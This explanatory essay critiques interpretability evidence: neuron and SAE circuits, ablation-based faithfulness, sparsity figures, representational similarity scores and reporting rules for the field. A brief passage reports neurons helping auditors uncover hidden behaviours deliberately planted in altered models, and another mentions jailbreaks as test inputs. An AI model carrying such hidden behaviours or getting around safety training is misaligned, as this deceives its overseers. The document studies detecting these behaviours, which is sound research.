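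They also looked at how the model answers questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method found 257 neurons for this example, and they sorted 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Turning a group up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six. Suppressing the Texas group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, changing one neuron from the "say a capital" group made the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most cases.

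These interventions are good evidence that the chosen neurons do what their labels suggest. But the 23 are a hand-picked 9% of the circuit, and the team had already excluded 12 neurons by hand. The example doesn't show that the other 234 have clear roles.

### What an ablation leaves in place

The claim that 200 neurons are enough also depends on what happens to the rest. Arora and colleagues measure *faithfulness*, the share of a behaviour that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated:

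faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

Here m(nothing) is the score with every candidate unit ablated, so a faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model. They also report *completeness*, which uses the same formula but ablates the circuit and keeps everything else. It should be close to 0, because a high value means other units can produce the behaviour without the circuit.

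Researchers can ablate a unit by setting it to zero (*zero ablation*) or to its average over a dataset (*mean ablation*). Suppose three neurons add the following amounts to m:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On this prompt | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| On average | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

A circuit that consists of neuron A alone scores 6 under mean ablation, because B and C keep their usual values. With everything ablated the score is 3, so faithfulness is (6 − 3)/(6 − 3) = 1. Under zero ablation, the same circuit scores 3 and ablating everything gives 0, so faithfulness is 3/6 = 0.5. Faithfulness under mean ablation measures how well the circuit accounts for the difference between this prompt and the average one. Under zero ablation, the circuit must also account for what the other neurons contribute to every prompt.

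Zero ablation and mean ablation are both defensible. Zero ablation can put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so some of the damage may come from how unusual that state is. Mean ablation depends on the dataset used to compute the averages.

The main results of Arora and colleagues use mean ablation, with zero ablation in an appendix. The averages on this benchmark come from sentences of the same kind, so a neuron that responds to any subject whose verb has not yet appeared keeps roughly its normal value even when it is outside the circuit. The attention layers, which move information between words, also keep working, because the ablation applies only to MLP neurons. The score compares only the two forms of the verb and does not measure whether the model would produce a verb at all. The 200 neurons are therefore enough to choose between "is" and "are" in a model that is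 otherwise set up for such a sentence. This result is useful, but narrower than the claim that 200 neurons do subject–verb agreement.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders examined this problem for circuits in general in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024). They found that faithfulness scores are very sensitive to seemingly minor changes in the ablation method, and concluded that a score reflects those choices as well as the circuit.

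### Goodfire's figures for a single model

In November 2026 Tigges and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a broader case for neurons. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each MLP layer consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When they ablated the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

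Neurons are selected separately for each token, so a neuron that is weak on one token may be among the strongest on the next. The figure therefore does not mean that the model could do without 92% of its neurons.

The 2.9% rise in loss also cannot be compared directly with the figures for the 2023 SAEs, because they are on different scales. Bricken and colleagues reported that their main SAE recovered 79% of the loss reduction that the MLP layer provides, and that their largest, with 131,072 features, recovered 94.5%. In a hypothetical model whose loss rises from 3.0 to 4.0 when the MLP layer is set to zero, recovering 79% gives a loss of 3.21, an increase of 7%, and recovering 94.5% gives 3.055, an increase of 1.8%. Comparing 2.9% with the 21% not recovered would therefore greatly exaggerate the difference between the methods. The real models differ too much for us to convert one figure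 into the other.

#### The 95% and the 73%

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. Using only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easier test than one that includes hard negatives.

The mix of passages matters too. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000, and the judge misclassifies 5% of the passages that activate it and 5% of those that don't. In a collection of 100,000 passages, the judge will correctly pick out 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron and wrongly pick out about 5,000 others, so fewer than 2% of its picks will be correct. If all its mistakes were missed firings, every pick would be correct. We would therefore need the two error rates separately to know how useful the descriptions are for searching ordinary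 text.

Another test replaced a neuron's activations with ones simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, measured only where activations were high and "as a proportion of a ceiling of damage restorable". If ablation did 10 points of damage and at most 8 were restorable, 73% would mean 5.8 points, or 58% of the total. Focusing on high activations is reasonable here because Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence in roughly the top 3% and bottom 3% of their range. They also used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which would be hard to do if the descriptions were badly wrong.

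testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts these results came from. The post welcomes the work but argues that an explanation is most valuable where a model does something unexpected. It suggests testing neurons on gibberish, on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself, and on *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. A description could be accurate on ordinary text and fail on all three.

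#### How 1.7% became 90%

Cammarata's estimate that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job comes from preliminary audits of a different model, Qwen3-32B. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. The essay sets these figures beside the 1.7% from 2023, but the model, unit, tools and criterion all changed between the two. The 2023 figure came from scoring predictions of whole neurons' activations in GPT-2 XL, while the newer figures came from judging what jobs poles do in Qwen3-32B. The percentages therefore don't show how much each change contributed to the difference, or whether networks have become much cleaner.

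Cammarata acknowledges how much the 90% figure depends on thresholds, and says the essay includes a number mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. It appears to have one job if you count only strong activations, but may appear to have two or three related jobs if you include weaker ones. For strong activations, in small samples, Cammarata puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%. The auditing tool also made the Titanic neuron look less specialized than it was. The tool looked only at the text before a word, so it listed unrelated jobs in places where the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next.

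Goodfire's choice of model may also have helped its case. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Lee and Wermter, 2026) compared expert neurons with those of *dense* models, which use the whole MLP layer for every token. It tested how well a few neurons could predict a labelled concept and found expert neurons consistently less polysemantic, especially when the router used a smaller part of the model. Results from a mixture-of-experts model might therefore be too optimistic for dense ones. But Cammarata reports that the two kinds look roughly similar, and Qwen3-32B, the source of the 90%, is dense.

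### A falling share and a rising count

On 28 November 2026, inneratom-ai published a reply based on 23 open models, 17 of them dense. It fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token, whereas Goodfire had fixed the share of neurons to keep and measured the loss.

In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons needed rose in every family:

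| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The two trends are compatible because

neurons needed = share needed × neurons in the model

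From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the number of neurons grows 36-fold while the share that are active falls by less than half, so the number of active neurons still grows about 20-fold. The share is the right measure of whether large models use their neurons selectively, but the count matters more to someone who has to inspect the active neurons to find out why a model chose a word, because the largest model has about 20 times as many to inspect.

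Part of the increase may come from the budget, which is 2.9% of the model's original loss. Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so their budget is smaller in absolute terms. A model with a loss of 3.0 has a budget of 0.087, and one with a loss of 2.0 has a budget of 0.058. The smaller budget would raise the larger model's count and its share. The count also covers all layers, so deeper models have more neurons to keep. That explains most of the increase between the two mixture-of-experts Granite models that inneratom-ai compared.

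The same reply shows how the choice of denominator affects Goodfire's own figure. The model has a *shared expert* that is on for every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. They kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts that the router had chosen, or 7.8%. Once the shared expert counts too, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. The figures fit a shared expert with 512 neurons, all of which stay on:

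(320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) = 18%

This is harsher than necessary, because many of the shared expert's neurons may be dispensable. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the 2.9% budget. The original figure therefore overstated the sparsity of the whole MLP layer, but 12% is still well below the 21.5% for the largest Gemma 3 model.

inneratom-ai raises one more doubt about expert neurons. Their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but only if we measure them on the tokens that the router sends them. In two models, an ordinary clustering method that grouped the same tokens without the router made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of the selectivity in those models therefore came from the sorting of the tokens. inneratom-ai did not run the check on Goodfire's model, where the router's choice depends much less on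 what the token is.

The reply's title, *LLMs are not already clean*, is a stronger claim than these results support. The results measure how many neurons a prediction needs, whereas Cammarata's 90% figure is about how many jobs each neuron has. A model could need 286,000 neurons per token even if every one of them had a single clear job. inneratom-ai has announced a separate labelling study to test the 90% figure.

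### What a neuron writes

Shone and Dunlap, fellows at the AI company Anthropic, judged neurons both by what activates them and by what they add to the model's output. The two approaches can give different numbers of concepts for the same neuron.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to prompts about the author of the Gospel of John. Judged by its inputs, the neuron looks like an arbitrary mixture, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases, which is to add "John". An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention the name.

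Their finding that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases concerns outputs. An MLP neuron can only add multiples of one fixed vector, so some consistency follows from the network's design. The 1% is still informative because that vector need not stand for a single concept. But the measure is lenient about words with more than one meaning. A neuron that adds "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money would seem to have one concept if we count words, but two if we count meanings.

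Shone and Dunlap read the vectors with the *J-lens*, a tool that translates activity in the middle of a model into the words that activity makes more likely. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the tool gives equal weight to measurements from many positions in a text, even though some of those positions are very noisy. Their improved version mostly discards the groups of activations that give poor results. If the original lens misses one of two concepts in a vector, the neuron will look cleaner than it is, so repeating the count with the improved lens would be a useful check.

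Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Facts are therefore fairly dense when measured by the number of units a behaviour needs. But the neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still interpret them. The network with one neuron was the reverse case, because it was as sparse as possible and still mixed two concepts.

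### SAE features against ordinary probes

Researchers who want to detect a known concept, such as harmful text, and have labelled examples can train an ordinary linear probe on all the activations at once, instead of relying on individual neurons or SAE features. This is a *dense* probe, because it can give weight to every activation. The SAE version, *k-sparse probing*, first picks the k features whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, and then trains a probe on those alone. Karvonen and colleagues use k = 1, 2 and 5, and focus on k = 1.

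SAE scores on this test can rise from one design to the next while a dense probe still beats them all. A study that compares only SAEs would not show this. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of their benchmark's tasks. They still use sparse probing to check whether a concept has its own feature, which a dense probe can't show.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They chose conditions in which SAE features ought to help, including scarce data and wrong labels. SAE probes did better on some datasets but had no consistent advantage over the ordinary methods. Arora and colleagues cite this result among the evidence that supervised methods often outperform SAEs.

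Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by their descriptions, top passages and outputs, without any labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in deliberately altered models.

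A ready-made set of units has an advantage for that last use, because nobody can collect labels for a behaviour they don't yet suspect. SAE researchers have long made this argument for their features. Neurons are now a competitive alternative, and using them requires no second network and leaves no reconstruction error.

### Different units for different places

The two sides may each be partly right, but about different parts of the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that models pack extra concepts into the residual stream but not into their MLP neurons. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons, and all layers share it, so the need for compression is much greater there. Packing concepts together in both places would create too much interference, and the work of correcting the resulting errors would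 probably outweigh the benefit. Linsefors also notes that when one method split a model's weights into components, it found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

Linsefors presents this as a current belief about models that use nearly all their capacity. It fits the results of Arora and colleagues fairly well. Values after the output projection are in residual stream coordinates, and measuring neurons there made circuits about 100 times larger. If Linsefors is right, an SAE may still be worth training on the residual stream even if one isn't necessary for the neurons.

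Arora and colleagues showed that neurons, measured at the right place, can match SAE features in the size of the circuit a simple behaviour needs. They reasonably ask researchers who propose new dictionary methods to include neurons in their comparisons. The evidence that SAE features are easier to describe comes from studies that rated both neurons and features with the same procedure. The newer figures of 90% and 1% are for neurons only, and in different models, so they can't show which of the two is easier to understand. A fair test would rate neurons and SAE features from the same layer of a current model, on the same passages, by both what activates them and what they add to the output.

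## Similarity scores that rise with model size

Neurons and SAE features describe a single network. Researchers also compare separately trained networks to find out whether they represent the world in similar ways. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that networks trained on different data, for different purposes and even on different kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, images and captions are shadows of the same world.

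Huh and colleagues' best-known evidence comes from Wikipedia images and their captions. They ran the images through vision models and the captions through language models, then measured how similarly the two kinds of model arranged them. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its arrangement of the captions resembled a vision model's arrangement of the images. They suggest three reasons: a network that has to do many tasks has fewer workable representations to choose from, a larger network is more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions, especially in larger networks.

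Larger networks also have wider embeddings and more layers, however, and either can raise a similarity score between networks that have nothing in common.

### Two similarity scores

Researchers compare two networks by checking whether inputs with similar embeddings in one also have similar embeddings in the other. They can't compare the embeddings number by number, because one may have 768 numbers and the other 4,096, and the first number in one has no counterpart in the other.

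*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) uses all pairs of inputs. For each network, we subtract the average embedding and fill a table K with the sum of products for every pair of inputs. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables:

CKA = Σ K_A(i, j) K_B(i, j) / √(Σ K_A(i, j)² × Σ K_B(i, j)²)

*Mutual nearest neighbours* uses only who is close to whom. For each input, we list its k nearest neighbours in each network and count how many are on both lists:

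neighbour score = average over inputs of (shared neighbours / k)

Suppose two networks each place six photographs on a line:

| | Dog 1 | Dog 2 | Cat 1 | Cat 2 | Car 1 | Car 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Network B | 20 | 21 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 |

With k = 1, the neighbour score is 1 because each photograph has the same nearest neighbour in both networks. CKA is only 0.24 because network A puts the cats between the dogs and the cars, while network B puts the cars in the middle.

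Huh and colleagues relied mainly on the neighbour score, with k = 10 and 1,024 captioned images. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) note that the original study found only a weak trend with CKA. They add that people who cite the hypothesis usually don't mention the small dataset or the one-to-one matching of images with captions.

### Wider embeddings

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed how much CKA depends on width. Take n inputs and give each network an embedding of d independent random numbers per input, so that the networks share nothing. The top of the CKA formula then averages d²(n − 1), and each sum under the root averages about d(n − 1)(n − 1 + d). Therefore

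CKA ≈ d / (n − 1 + d) = r / (1 + r), where r = d / (n − 1)

The neighbour score behaves differently. Each of an input's k neighbours in one network has a chance of k/(n − 1) of being on the other network's list, whatever the width. With 1,024 inputs and k = 10, unrelated networks would score:

| Numbers per embedding | r | CKA by chance | Neighbour score by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
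| 1,023 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4,092 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

CKA rises because of the diagonal of each table, which holds each input's product with itself. These products grow in proportion to d, while the product of two unrelated inputs typically grows only with the square root of d. In a wide network the diagonal therefore dominates, and two tables with large diagonals look alike whatever else they contain. Using more inputs reduces this effect. With 100,000 inputs, the chance level in the bottom row would be 0.04 instead of 0.80.

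Real embeddings are less extreme than random numbers, because they vary much more in some directions than in others. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of CKA when one network's inputs are randomly reordered:

chance CKA = √(P_A × P_B) / (n − 1)

P is the *participation ratio*, roughly the number of dimensions over which the embeddings actually spread. Two networks with 4,096 numbers per embedding but a participation ratio of 50 would have a chance CKA of about 0.05, so estimating the effect from a network's nominal width can greatly overstate it. Still, when Gröger and colleagues compared real vision models of different widths on the same 1,024 images, the level that CKA could reach by chance rose with width (correlation 0.88).

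### More layers to choose from

Nobody knows in advance which layer of a vision model corresponds to which layer of a language model. Huh and colleagues, like many others, therefore compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and reported the highest score. A 12-layer vision model and a 32-layer language model give 384 scores to choose from, and replacing the language model with an 80-layer one raises the number to 960.

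The highest of many chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few. If the scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the best of 4 would be about 1.0 standard deviation above the average, the best of 100 about 2.5 and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so real networks produce fewer independent scores. But when Gröger and colleagues simulated pairs of models with unrelated random layers, the best CKA rose as the number of layers increased from 2 to 128.

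Such inflation has little effect on the neighbour score. If we treat the inputs as independent, the score's chance values vary by only about 0.001 with 1,024 inputs and k = 10, so even the best of 1,000 unrelated layer pairs would score about 0.013.

### Correcting the maximum by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for width and depth together with a null model made by shuffling the captions:

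1. Match each image with its own caption, compute the score for every pair of layers, and keep the highest. Call it T.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image gets a random one. Compute all the scores again, using the same shuffle for every layer of the language model, and keep the highest.
3. Repeat step 2 several hundred times.
4. Sort T and the shuffled maxima together and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of them exceed. With 200 shuffles, τ is the 191st smallest of the 201 values.
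5. Calculate the corrected score:

corrected score = (T − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if T is below τ

Shuffling breaks only the link between each image and its caption, leaving each network's width, depth and table of products unchanged. A perfect score of 1 remains 1.

Step 2 has to keep the maximum because T is a maximum. If researchers corrected each pair of layers separately and then reported the highest score, that score would still be inflated by chance because it was selected from several hundred. Gröger and colleagues tried this, and the scores still rose with depth.

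Suppose a small language model gets a raw CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.40, and a large one gets 0.80 with a threshold of 0.70. Both corrected scores are 0.33, so the whole increase in raw CKA came from the higher threshold.

They applied the correction to 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, using the same kind of data as Huh and colleagues. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's ability. Procrustes similarity measures how well one set of embeddings can be rotated onto the other, and they calculated it for only 48 of the pairings.

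| Score | Correlation before correction | After |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA, version designed to have no chance level | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour score, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour score, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend in neighbour scores barely changes, while the trend in global scores shrinks a great deal. Gröger and colleagues sometimes say the global trend "disappears", which is a little strong for a correlation of 0.45. All 204 pairings also stayed significantly above chance on both kinds of score, so vision and language models do share some global structure. It is less clear whether they share more of it as they grow.

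Gröger and colleagues also tried a form of CKA that counts only very close pairs of inputs. Its raw scores were near 1, but its corrected scores were near 0. They concluded that networks increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how near those neighbours are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, and describe it as a refinement of the original claim.

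#### A choice inside the correction

Shi and colleagues argue that correcting the maximum can remove a real trend in CKA. The layers with the highest chance level set the threshold, and they may not be the layers that agree best. Suppose the best pair of layers has a CKA of 0.50 and a chance level of 0.05, while another pair in the same two models has a chance level of 0.40. The correction compares 0.50 with roughly 0.40 and gives 0.17, whereas comparing the best pair with its own chance level would give 0.47. If larger models have more layers with high chance levels, their corrected scores can fall even when their best layers agree more.

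In the first LLaMA family of language models, the correlation between size and CKA was 0.68 before the correction and −0.85 after it. Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from each model's embeddings alone, without looking at how well the models matched. When they fixed the layer in advance, either halfway through the language model or at the end, corrected CKA kept the direction of its trend with size. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

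This explanation doesn't easily account for one row of the table. The second version of CKA averages zero by chance at every pair of layers, so a high threshold from the wrong layers shouldn't be a problem for it, yet its trend vanished completely. The correction is still a valid test of whether two models share anything at all, but it is less reliable for measuring which pair of models shares more.

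### Ten neighbours among a thousand or a million

The neighbour score passed the test for width and depth, but it depends on the number of inputs. Koepke and colleagues searched for the neighbours of the 1,024 Wikipedia images in increasingly large collections. For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the score with k = 10 fell from 0.135 among 1,024 captioned images to 0.008 among 15 million. With k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

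In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be the only other vehicle, so both models will find it. In a large collection, the vision model may find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so the results no longer match even though both are good.

Part of the fall therefore comes from the test becoming stricter as the collection grows. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,024 inputs but the closest 0.001% of a million. Koepke and colleagues checked whether this explains the whole fall by comparing models of the same kind. With k = 1, two sizes of OpenLLaMA scored between 0.59 and 0.62 against each other at every collection size, and two sizes of DINOv2 scored between 0.35 and 0.45. Scores between two vision models or two language models fell at most twofold over a range in which scores between vision and language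 models fell fiftyfold, so the stricter test alone can't account for the fall. When a language model rewrote a million captions at about 500 words each, the scores between vision and language models were higher but still fell as the collection grew.

When k is always 1% of the inputs, agreement between vision and language stays about the same as the collection grows. Among a million images, better language models no longer agree more with DINOv2 when k is 10, but they still do when k is 10,000. So the original trend was real, but it concerned broad groups of similar things. Koepke and colleagues point out that the result of Gröger and colleagues also concerns broad groups, because 10 neighbours out of 1,024 is hardly local.

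Relative to chance, the score rises as the collection grows. A score of 0.135 is about 14 times the chance level for 1,024 inputs, and 0.008 is about 12,000 times the chance level for 15 million. A defender of convergence could say that the evidence got stronger. Koepke and colleagues answer that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so a score of about 1% can't mean convergence, however unlikely it is by chance. Their answer holds against the claim that the representations become the same. The ratio does show that some fine detail is shared, although they found that most of the matches left in the largest collections were near-duplicates that their filter had missed.

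#### Newer models and several captions per image

Koepke and colleagues also extended the original comparison to newer language models, 55 in all, keeping the 1,024 images. The old trend partly continues when ability is measured by predicting text or completing everyday scenarios. When it is measured by science questions, arithmetic, general knowledge or logic, agreement with DINOv2 levels off, and the old trend line predicts the newer models' similarity scores worse than their average would.

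The neighbour score also depends on how many images share a caption, a weakness that supports neither side. Each Wikipedia image in the test had one caption, although an image can have many good descriptions. When Koepke and colleagues raised the number of images per caption from 1 to 12, the neighbour score fell from 0.119 to 0.012, while CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 on the same embeddings. An image's closest neighbours were now other images with the same caption, while the caption's closest neighbours were different captions. Koepke and colleagues treat the drop as a limitation of the score, not as evidence that the models disagree.

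### Links without distances

CKA and neighbour scores differ in two ways. CKA compares numerical similarities across the whole dataset, while the neighbour score checks only which points are on each point's list of nearest neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) tried to separate the effects of these two differences.

They needed a score that covers the whole dataset but ignores distances, so they used the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. A tree for n inputs has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of these links that two networks' trees have in common. After the shuffling correction, it rose with model ability much as the neighbour score did, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairings.

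You and colleagues then gave each shared neighbour or link a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how well the networks agreed about its length:

weight = exp(−|log(length in A / length in B)| / t)

The lengths in each network are first put on a common scale. A smaller t reduces the weight more for the same difference in length. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 for t = 1, 0.39 for t = 0.1 and less than 0.0001 for t = 0.01.

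| Strictness | Neighbour score that remains | Tree score that remains |
|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| t = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| t = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Stricter weights were bound to lower the scores, as You and colleagues acknowledge. The upward trend with ability also flattened at both scales, which is more informative. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs belong together, locally and globally, but much less on distances.

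The local and global results are less independent than they look. The minimum spanning tree includes every input's link to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models, so the tree score mostly repeats the neighbour score with k = 1. The remaining shared links join separate groups and are the only global part. They were more common than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they increase with model size. This objection doesn't affect the finding about distances, which fits what Gröger and colleagues saw with their close-range version of CKA.

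### Which convergence claim the evidence supports

Some versions of the claim are stronger than others. If two networks agree on all distances, they must also agree on the order of those distances, and therefore on every list of neighbours. The reverse doesn't follow, as the six photographs showed. Shi and colleagues treat the original hypothesis as the strongest version, because the idealised networks in its theory agree on every distance, but they judge that its main evidence supports one of the weakest versions.

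None of these experiments supports the claim that vision and language models agree on all distances. Whether their agreement on overall layout grows is disputed, because the result depends on how one corrects CKA. The evidence for growing agreement on broad neighbourhoods is good for the models that Huh and colleagues studied and mixed for newer ones. Agreement on fine neighbourhoods is low, and among a million images it no longer clearly rises as the language model improves.

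Huh and colleagues do not seem to have published a direct reply to these criticisms. They had already named one limit, which is that different senses capture different information, so touch could convey an object's shape but not its colour. Koepke and colleagues thank Phillip Isola, one of the original researchers, for discussing their disagreements openly. Isola also worked on *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026), which calls the extent of convergence unclear and describes the agreement between vision and language as mostly coarse.

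That study tests for shared structure without using a similarity score. Schnaus and colleagues gave their program embeddings of images and captions, but not the pairings. The program sorted each set into 30 clusters, matched the clusters by their arrangement, and then refined a rotation from one space into the other. On average, about 15% of the candidates ended up closer to an item than its true partner did, compared with 50% for random matching. Width can't produce this result, because unrelated embeddings would stay at 50% at any width. The rotation also let a language model's embeddings sort photographs into ten categories with 47.4% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. But a model trained on 400 million captioned images puts only 0.06% of candidates ahead of the true partner, so the shared structure is far from enough to identify the right caption, though it can locate the right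 region.

Even full agreement between networks would not show what they agree about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes a modest reading of the hypothesis, in which models converge on the same statistics of their data, from a strong one, in which they recover the structure of reality. It argues that the hypothesis has not yet met the requirements of the strong reading. Koepke and colleagues say that models trained on overlapping internet data should be expected to agree on broad categories. A high similarity score can't distinguish the effect of overlapping data from a shared grasp of the world, because either would produce one.

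## Reporting rules that would expose these choices

Most of the inflated findings came to light because somebody outside the original team reran the experiment, often years later. Linzen published baselines for the analogy test three years after the test itself. Readers could have judged such findings much sooner if the first papers had included a few more numbers. Eight rules would cover most of the cases:

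1. *State every restriction on the permitted answers, and give the score without it.* Readers would have seen analogy accuracy fall from 0.74 to 0.21 once the question's own words were allowed.
2. *Report the strongest simple baseline.* For plurals, the word nearest to the singular noun is the right answer 70% of the time.
3. *Run the whole analysis on a null model.* Descriptions of SAE features scored about as well on large random transformers as on trained ones.
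4. *Show randomly drawn units beside chosen ones.* The car-and-dog circuit became standard evidence for superposition, though one of its discoverers never saw a second example.
5. *Test on more than one dataset.* One BERT neuron seemed to detect questions about songs in one dataset and dated events in another.
6. *Correct for the search.* The best of several hundred pairs of layers gets a high similarity score partly by luck.
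7. *Report the result under the main reasonable alternatives.* With different thresholds and vocabularies, the same embedding completed "man is to doctor as woman is to…" with "nurse", "midwife" or "gynecologist".
8. *Word the claim to match the measurement.* A successful probe shows that a property is readable from a network, which is less than showing that the network uses it.

### Published proposals

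Some of these rules come from the researchers who found the problems. Linzen asked future analogy studies to report the nearest-word baseline, and Bolukbasi and colleagues, after studying BERT's neurons, asked researchers to use several datasets. Other researchers have proposed more complete procedures.

Korznikov and colleagues wrote a short protocol for anyone who argues from standard scores that a new SAE design learns meaningful features:

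1. Train the Frozen Decoder, the Frozen Encoder and the Soft-Frozen Decoder alongside the new SAE, on the same data and with the same settings.
2. Score all four on whatever measures the argument relies on.
3. Repeat with several random seeds where feasible.
4. Judge the gap on each measure separately, with no overall pass or fail.

The protocol also specifies that the Frozen Decoder's random directions come from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's activations, so they already tend to align with the directions in which the activations vary most. This should make it a stronger baseline than a decoder whose directions are drawn uniformly.

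*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* has a wider scope, so it lists several kinds of null model, such as networks with random weights and shuffled labels, and lets authors choose among them if they report the choice. It requires authors to state which behaviour and inputs they are explaining, what kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measured the fit. They should then report how much their best explanation still gets wrong, how uncertain it is, how it compares with null models, and whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic. Authors would have to disclose a short list of permitted candidates as an assumption. However, the proposal doesn't require them to report the score without that restriction, which would have exposed the exclusion rule most quickly.

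It also addresses the possibility that several explanations may fit equally well, which Korznikov and colleagues' protocol does not. The paper's example is a tiny network with an input X that is either 0 or 1. Neurons A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. If we set B to zero, the output is still always correct, so a circuit consisting only of A has perfect faithfulness, and so does one consisting only of B. Comparing them with a null model wouldn't show which is right, because both would beat it equally well.

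A further experiment rules out the A-only explanation. If A is set to 0 while X is 1 and B is left alone, that explanation predicts an output of 0, but the network gives 1. If no available experiment distinguishes the candidate explanations, the authors should report all that fit instead of picking one.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, focus on causal wording. They want researchers to state in the abstract whether a claim is causal, list the assumptions behind it, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. Barez and colleagues propose a comparison that suits circuits, which is to ablate a random set of components the same size as the circuit and check whether this does less damage than ablating the circuit itself. They also want researchers to report the findings that changed with the random seed alongside those that held up.

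In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) pair common pitfalls with checks, such as using random slices of data to guard against cherry-picking. They expect any such list to need constant revision and propose a shared platform where researchers could revise it and post replications and negative results that are too small for a paper.

### Preregistration, registered reports and multiverse analysis

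Psychologists have tried stronger remedies. In *preregistration*, researchers file a dated analysis plan before they see the results. In a *registered report*, a journal reviews the plan and agrees in advance to publish the study whatever the results. In a *multiverse analysis*, researchers repeat the analysis with every reasonable combination of choices and report all the results.

The evidence is better for registered reports than for preregistration alone. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Some of that gap may arise because many registered reports are replications of doubtful findings, but psychologists' hypotheses are unlikely to be right 96% of the time.

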